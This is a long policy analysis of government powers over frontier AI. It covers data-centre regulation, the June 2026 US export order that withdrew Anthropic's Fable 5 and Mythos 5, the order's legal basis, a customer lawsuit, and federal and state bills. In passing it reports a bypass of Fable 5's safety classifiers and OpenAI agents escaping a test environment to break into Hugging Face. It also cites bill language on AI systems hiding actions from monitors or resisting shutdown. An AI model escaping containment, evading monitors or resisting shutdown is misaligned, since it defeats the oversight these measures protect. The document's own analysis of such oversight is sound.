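A host state can regulate a data centre because the building is on its land, without needing an elaborate theory of exports. It can, for example, demand information. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two figures and question the operator of a site that has declared 50,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 20,000. They would not catch small breaches of the American rule this way, because 758 H100s with cooling use only about one megawatt, too little to distinguish from normal variation in power use at a site the size of DayOne Nusajaya.

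The host government can also stop a data centre before it opens. A large site needs planning permission, a grid connection and often environmental permits for its generators. Texas, where OpenAI has its Abilene site, paused grid approvals in August 2026. A pause like this can cause expensive delays to a project that already has its land, money and chips. But sites already connected to the grid keep running, and a developer that can get gas turbines may choose not to wait for a connection.

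Governments have so far used these powers mainly to protect electricity supplies, land and water. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022, and Ireland's grid operator has largely refused new connections around Dublin since about the same time. Officials would probably need a new law to refuse a connection because they distrusted a developer's safety tests, since planning and energy statutes rarely mention such tests. A refusal might also just move the project to a neighbouring country. Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor in Malaysia, where DayOne Nusajaya now stands.

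Cutting the power to a working site is the most drastic option. A 2025 Texas law requires large users that connect from 2026 onwards to be able to reduce their demand when the grid is close to failing, and it lets the grid operator order them to do so. Using such a switch against a dangerous training run would stop it at once, but would also cut off every other customer in the building. A host state that wants to stop a single model would do better to send its order to the cloud company, which can disconnect one tenant without affecting the rest.

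## What can governments control when the model is software?

When a cloud company disconnects a customer, it stops everything the customer was doing on its machines. A government worried about one model can go to the developer instead, and what it can achieve that way depends mainly on who holds the model's weights.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

With a hosted model, the weights stay with the developer or its cloud partner, so the developer can check what passes between the model and its users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests to Fable 5 and its answers for signs of dangerous hacking. If they find any, they stop Fable 5 from responding, and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Users never receive the weights or the classifiers, so Anthropic can change either for everyone at once. It can also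 close one account or switch the model off for all users.

When someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer's classifiers don't protect that copy unless the user installs them. A user with some skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. A website that distributes the weights can delete them, but that only prevents new downloads from that site.

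Governments struggled to control the spread of software long before modern AI. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away an encryption program named PGP, when American law treated strong encryption as a munition that needed an export licence. Copies soon appeared abroad. US Customs opened a criminal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. By then people around the world were using the program, and a conviction would not have removed their copies.

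Some customers run a developer's model on a closed network, an arrangement between using a hosted model and downloading one. In 2026, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic was a security risk partly because it could keep hidden access to models inside national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument in August and found that Anthropic had no such access. A government that wanted to switch off a model on a closed network would therefore have to order whoever runs the machines to do it.

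### The order of 12 June

The US government's restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best test so far of government control over a hosted model. The two are the public and partner-only versions of one Anthropic model, and Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June. By the end of that week, officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

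At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving a foreign national access in any country, including the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Foreign nationals here are people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so a German engineer on a temporary work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office would lose access, while a German colleague with a green card would keep it.

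Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time. R Street, a Washington think tank, points out that people sign up with an email address and aren't asked for their citizenship. An internet address gives a rough location, but users can disguise it, and location wouldn't reveal the nationality of the German engineer in San Francisco. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one customer may give thousands of employees access. By midnight, Anthropic had disabled both models for every user worldwide, though its older models stayed available.

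The government began to relax the order two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The list was much easier to apply than the first order, because Anthropic could check whether a customer was on it without asking about anyone's nationality. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

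Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming work. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane note that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and provides no right to a hearing or an appeal.

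Within 18 days, the American government had taken a model away from hundreds of millions of people and obtained a change to its safeguards for all of them. It could do so because Anthropic's managers, money and most important contracts are in the United States. Canada or Germany could have banned Fable 5 at home, but Anthropic could have given up that market and carried on elsewhere. Foreign governments also had no say in the shutdown. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos only days before the order took it away.

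The order had less effect on the models' development. It barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but did not tell Anthropic to stop training, and its American staff could keep working with both. Chatham House similarly argues that restrictions imposed around the time of release do nothing to slow the most advanced research.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, who had been the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended the order in public. According to his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the bypass as giving users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety.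 He said the government used export controls reluctantly and as a last resort.

Asked about the order at a House committee hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House about the model (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread. He said CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, does such evaluations. According to Semafor, officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

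Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described a much smaller problem. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence, that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and that testers had still not found a universal jailbreak. It argued that if governments withdrew models over a single narrow bypass, they would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

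Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws and reported that several less capable ones could find them, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated. Anthropic says officials never raised the concern about China with it, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026).

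Outsiders can't settle this, because the government has not published its evaluation and Anthropic did the comparison between models itself. But the two sides disagree about fewer facts than their language suggests. Anthropic accepts that someone got past a safeguard and that the model then produced code for an attack. Sacks's and Kessler's reported remarks don't rule out that other models could have produced it too. Sacks is the only source for the claim that Anthropic refused to act, and Anthropic's two public statements don't mention an earlier request.

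Much of the remaining dispute is about when a government should restrict a model. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental approach, in which officials ask whether the model lets an attacker do something that other available tools don't, from a capability approach, in which they restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if others have it too. Anthropic's defence relies on the incremental approach, and it is a good defence if the tests are right, because a letter to Anthropic doesn't restrict Kimi. But a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act only after it has spread. The capability approach avoids that delay, though it can seem excessive. Hoefer adds that it is also easier to apply, since the incremental approach requires up-to-date knowledge of every competing model.

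On the public evidence, the order probably kept little from attackers. But officials had to decide within days and could reasonably have feared that a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one. Kessler's reference to CAISI does little to support the government's decision. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government may still have been right, because a strong safeguard can have a dangerous gap, but Kessler didn't explain what CAISI had found before 12 June.

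### The legal basis for the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS can use one to require a company to get a licence for certain exports, immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly often to stop American companies from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one to restrict access to an AI model, and no earlier letter had been so broad.

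Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

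Neither section fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. It adds that nobody had used that worry to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. Members of Congress say section 4817 requires interagency review and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology, and they asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't need one.

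Even if both provisions apply, BIS can require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer. The government therefore has to explain what Anthropic was exporting when a foreigner used Fable 5. It could point to the model's weights, access to the running model, or its answers.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Rozenshtein thinks the weights are the best fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. Sending a copy from Anthropic to Toronto would look much like sending any other controlled file. But ordinary users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

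Access is harder to fit into the law. For foreigners inside the United States, the government would have to rely on the rule on deemed exports. Under § 734.13 of the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer who shows a Chinese colleague in Texas the controlled design of a chip has exported it to China under this rule.

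The argument depends on what "release" means. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, looks at how BIS explained the word in a 2016 rule. BIS wrote that letting a person see an item briefly does not necessarily release its technology, and that a theoretical chance of access to the technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. By that standard, a user who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the reply has learned very little about how the model works. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology.

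The government could reply that users can extract the technology bit by bit through distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which the machine runs but people can barely read. Under the regulations, giving controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but giving the same person object code is not. This exemption applies even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, slowly and imperfectly. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make providing access to a hosted model one.

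This is a good argument, though the comparison has limits. Distillation seems to be more useful to competitors than reverse-engineered object code usually is, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers use it. The exemption also applies only to foreigners inside the United States. When the user is in Toronto, only the model's answer crosses the border. The government doesn't need to claim a deemed export in that case, but it does have to show that the regulations cover the answer.

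BIS's own record also counts against it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that a customer who uses software on someone else's servers, without receiving its code or technology, has not received an export. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and they were still on BIS's website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which members would have had little reason to pass if they thought BIS already had power over remote use. When BIS restricted the remote use of chips in November, it argued that it was controlling the chips and not the service. That argument can't justify the June order, because Anthropic didn't send foreign users any hardware or weights.

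The remaining possibility is that export controls cover the model's answers. Under the Export Control Reform Act, "technology" includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 gave a user in Minsk detailed instructions for building one, Rozenshtein thinks the answer would arguably be controlled technology, in which case Anthropic would have exported it by sending it. This theory doesn't depend on how much users learn about the model's design, because the user plainly receives the answer.

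Most of Fable 5's answers, however, are about things like spreadsheets and holiday plans. To justify blocking them all, the government would have to argue that Anthropic couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones, which leads back to the dispute about the safeguards. Another problem is that Lutnick's letter restricted the two models by name and didn't mention particular answers. Mayer Brown adds that he never identified the controlled items that the models would help someone build. Harvard Law Review also doubts that he could control answers the model hasn't written yet, since BIS has said that potential access to technology isn't a release.

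### How strong was the government's case?

Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both think that export law covers weights, and both doubt that it covers mere use of a model. Rozenshtein wrote that it was "far from clear" that remote use is an export. Their verdicts sound further apart, because he called the legal framework "facially plausible" while the Review found its application to Fable 5 "novel and uncertain". He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which powers the government was using. The Harvard essay came later and could examine the letter's wording.

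That wording matters most for the theory about the model's answers, which was the government's most promising basis for applying the order to ordinary users. The government would have had a stronger case if Lutnick had named the controlled hacking tools, explained how the model's answers would help people build them and limited the order to the countries listed in § 744.22. It would still have needed to justify making Anthropic block harmless answers too. As written, the order seems to have had a weak legal basis for most of the people it affected, though no court has ruled on this.

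Other laws might not have served the government any better. The Treasury can use its sanctions powers over some cloud services, and already does so against Russia. But Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review. The Biden administration put the weights of the most capable closed models on the export-control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later. The rule would not have restricted use of the models anyway, because it covered only their weights.

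Export regulations also exempt software that its owner has published widely. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exemption. The exemption seems to suit an open-weight model better, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 but never released the software itself. If published weights qualify, publishing them removes a model from American export law and from the government's practical control at the same time.

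### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, and they had been using Fable 5 to build the product. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to set the order aside. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

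Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, was worried about the precedent as well as his own company, and asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another developer, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

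*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case within days of the controls ending. The judge therefore never had to decide whether using a hosted model is an export. This could easily happen again, because an order that lasts two or three weeks can seriously harm a customer but will usually end before a court reaches the merits. The developer has the most at stake and the best lawyers, but it may prefer to negotiate with officials whose approval it wants for its next model.

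### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), concerns the evidence as much as the law. The members asked who had evaluated the model and whether Commerce had held other models, including open-weight ones, to the same standard. They asked when officials had first told Anthropic of their concerns and whether the company had been able to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to restore access, and requested answers by 26 June.

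Kessler addressed a few of these points in July, when he named CAISI as the source of evaluations and acknowledged that there had been no interagency review. Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

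MLex reported that Kessler thought public rules for the whole industry were "going to happen". He also said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the June executive order on voluntary testing. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, but it is hard for a developer to refuse a request from a government that has just switched off a competitor's product. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, without any known export order.

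BIS could give developers more certainty without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency could identify which technical abilities concern it and publish a temporary entry on the export-control list. Developers could then test a model against the entry before release. This would address the complaint that the government singled out Anthropic, but it would not settle whether access to a model counts as an export.

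### One rule applied to goods, cloud services and software

The June order took effect within hours and in every country, which no chip control has done. Some of its critics still concluded that export controls don't work on software at all. R Street argues that these controls need physical chokepoints, because officials follow goods by serial number, assess the places that store them and visit buyers to see how they use them. None of this is possible with an online service, but the servers were a chokepoint, and Anthropic could act on all of them. The government could easily make Anthropic switch the model off but could not make it exclude only foreigners.

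R Street's argument fits open-weight models much better than hosted ones. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that hosted models stay on American servers while people abroad use their abilities. Published weights are on thousands of other people's machines, and nobody can contain them in practice.

A rule of "no release until tested" is simplest to apply to a car, because a regulator can test the finished product before anyone drives it. Controls on chip shipments and rented clusters let a government act earlier, but at that point there is no new model to test. An inspector can check that a chip meets the legal limit on speed, but can't tell from that what the buyer will train on it. A cluster provider could at most ask for the customer's safety plan and the test results for its previous model. A model, whether hosted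 or open-weight, can be tested fully only near the end of training, when staff may already be using it.

Some breaches are also easier to see than others. If a developer skips the tests and publishes its weights, everyone will know that day, but it will be too late to do anything about the copies. If it instead gives three partners access to a hosted model under a confidentiality agreement, the government can still cut off access but may never find out. Smuggled chips can be hard to notice and hard to recover.

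Withdrawing a model may not fully undo its release. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 after three days, but users kept everything the model had written by then, including any attack code. Car recalls are also incomplete, because some owners never bring the car in.

The table assumes that each government has passed the rule and is willing to enforce it.

| What the seller or developer releases | Who can enforce the rule | How early | Is a breach visible? | Can a government undo it? |
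|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | The country of sale, through customs, registration and the importer | Before the first sale | Usually, because cars need registration, though a faked test can stay hidden for years | Mostly, through a recall |
| Chip shipment | The supplier state, and the United States for most advanced chips made abroad | Before the chips leave, often months before training | Often not, if the buyer resells them | Rarely, though the supplier can refuse later orders |
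| Rented cluster | The host state, the cloud company's home state and, for American chips, the United States | Before the customer gets access | The provider can see the amount of use but usually not its purpose | Access, within minutes; weights the customer has copied, no |
| Hosted model | The developer's home state everywhere; the host state on its own servers; a market state within its borders | Before the first outside user, or before internal use if the law covers it | Yes for a public release; often not for private or internal use | Access, within hours; answers that users have saved, no |
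| Open-weight model | The developer's home state before publication; afterwards, each state against users in its own territory | Only before publication | Yes, at once | No |

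## What powers do Washington and the US states hold over developers?

Most of the companies that train the strongest models are American, so the US government can reach their staff, money and servers more easily than any other government can. Congress has never passed a law requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. In 2026 the Trump administration gained influence over releases, mostly through requests. Developers had reason to agree, because in June the government had used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The states have written most of the binding safety rules, and Congress is debating whether states may keep those rules.

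### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. Technology executives and his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly called him to object (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its wider release. Tom's Hardware reports that the version he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

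The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates a category called the "covered frontier model" and a procedure for handling one:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials.
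2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The developer can decline to take part at any stage. If it does take part, the government gets the model before the first selected customers do, which may be well before the public release. The test covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

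The order also states that nothing in this procedure authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This assurance is limited, because officials keep their powers under other laws, including the export controls that the commerce secretary used against Anthropic ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) worried instead that, because the threshold is secret, officials can widen or narrow the review without telling the public and might use it to extract concessions from developers. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised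 considering whether release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House reviewed the finished version with company staff at a meeting that month but decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who described it to Axios for *Scoop*. They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside it.

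The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. From a safety perspective, this gap is odd, because publishing the weights is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to send them to the NSA, so including open models would mainly have slowed American ones. Axios reported that Nvidia staff attended the meetings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, the week before. It isn't known whether he influenced the exclusion.

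During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. This measure deals with internal use more directly than any other federal measure, but its effect is likely to be small. Officials encouraged companies to send models as close as possible to public release, and staff might already have been using such models for months.

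When Axios published its reports, nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could be among the trusted partners. The autumn's dispute over Britain's early access partly answers that question. Allies can apparently see models early if Washington agrees, but they have no published rule to rely on.

### Is this "de facto licensing"?

When OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access to a small group of vetted users because the administration had asked it to. The framework did not exist yet, and no export order against OpenAI is known. By then, Anthropic's newest models had been offline for two weeks.

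In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the system that has developed since then "de facto" licensing. The White House denies that it approves releases, and legally it is right, because a developer that ignored the request would break no law. Under a true licensing system, such as the one for new medicines, selling without approval is an offence.

Skipping the voluntary tests would be risky in practice, because the head of export controls has hinted that developers who do so could face the same treatment as Anthropic.

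The description therefore fits a handful of American developers with closed models that are good at hacking, but not open-weight developers or companies with weaker models. Officials are also not publicly known to have used the framework to refuse a release outright. For the developers it does fit, the arrangement is in some ways worse than a licence. Licence applicants usually know the criteria and can appeal against a refusal, while here the criteria are secret and there is no known route of appeal.

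### Contracts, investigations and promises

The government is also a large customer. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. Agencies can write such conditions into contracts, which developers can decline. The Pentagon went further when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge ruled in August that the label was illegal.

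The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices, which could include claiming safeguards that a developer doesn't have. But the FTC can't require a safety test before release, and it usually can't fine a company for a first deception because it has to obtain an order and then show that the company broke it.

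A president may be able to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to get information from developers. The Act lets presidents put government orders ahead of private ones and survey the industries that national defence depends on. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could restore the reporting requirement without a new statute, provided Congress keeps renewing the Act, most of which is temporary. Using the Act to stop a release would stretch it much further, because it was designed to increase production.

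On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump in which they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, but the FTC might be able to bring a deception case against a company that publicly promises an audit and never commissions one.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills in the House of Representatives would replace some of this improvisation with statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one of them, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. As introduced, it would apply to any company in American or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the compute thought to have gone into GPT-4. The definition doesn't depend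 on where the company is, so it could include a Chinese developer with American customers, although collecting a fine from one would be difficult.

The duties grow with the size of the developer. All developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit. About every three months, they would send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

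The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. These companies would have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the department, to report at least every six months. The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill, the test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Benefits and risk are both so hard to estimate that an optimistic developer could defend almost anything, so the test depends heavily on the verifier's independence.

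The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving a weapon, an unsupervised attack or crime by the model, or its escape from control.
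2. The secretary gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time, and then issues a provisional order. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions, the secretary must publish a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

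Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other breaches carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

This procedure would have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June, because Lutnick would have had to describe the danger and set out the conditions for lifting the order. But until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it, so an episode as short as June's could still end before a judge reviewed it.

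The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another order like the one in June, because a future secretary could again cite foreign military intelligence services instead of a catastrophe. The developer would then have to persuade a court that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason for the order.

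### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the other bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut down its system. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of compute at cloud prices, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A developer that only publishes weights would probably fall outside the bill, and would in any case be unable to shut down copies that others run.

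The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step after a "covered incident". One kind of incident is unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Others require no damage, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor or resisting a lawful shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

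Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover that incident, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the breach began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents escaped. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the definition.

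### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. No AI bill had reached the House floor by September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill not passed by then lapses and has to start again.

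Any frontier AI law in 2027 will probably need Republican support. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but they will have only 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for developers whose models help build their successors.

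### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on such risks and report a serious danger.

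New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same two thresholds but gives developers less time to report an incident and sets higher penalties for repeat violations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office also lists Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related frontier-safety statute.

| Law or bill | Main coverage | Time to report a serious incident | Who could stop a model? | Highest civil penalty |
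|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Same thresholds | 72 hours | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for two larger tiers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Commerce secretary | $10 million a day |
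| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million in compute and $500 million in yearly revenue from the system | 15 days | Homeland Security secretary | $20 million a day |

California and New York have power over developers for different reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's attorney general can sue them in local courts. New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Most developers come under it because they have customers there, just as a foreign developer comes under the law of a country where it sells. A developer could in theory withdraw from the New York market, but it would lose Wall Street's business.

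The penalties are small for companies that spend billions of dollars on a single data centre. Requiring developers to publish their frameworks probably has more effect. Once a framework is public, journalists and the developer's own staff can compare the developer's conduct with its promises, and the state can sue over a breach.

### Can Washington override the states?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Technology companies have asked Congress for a single national standard, and Republicans have tried several times to provide one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

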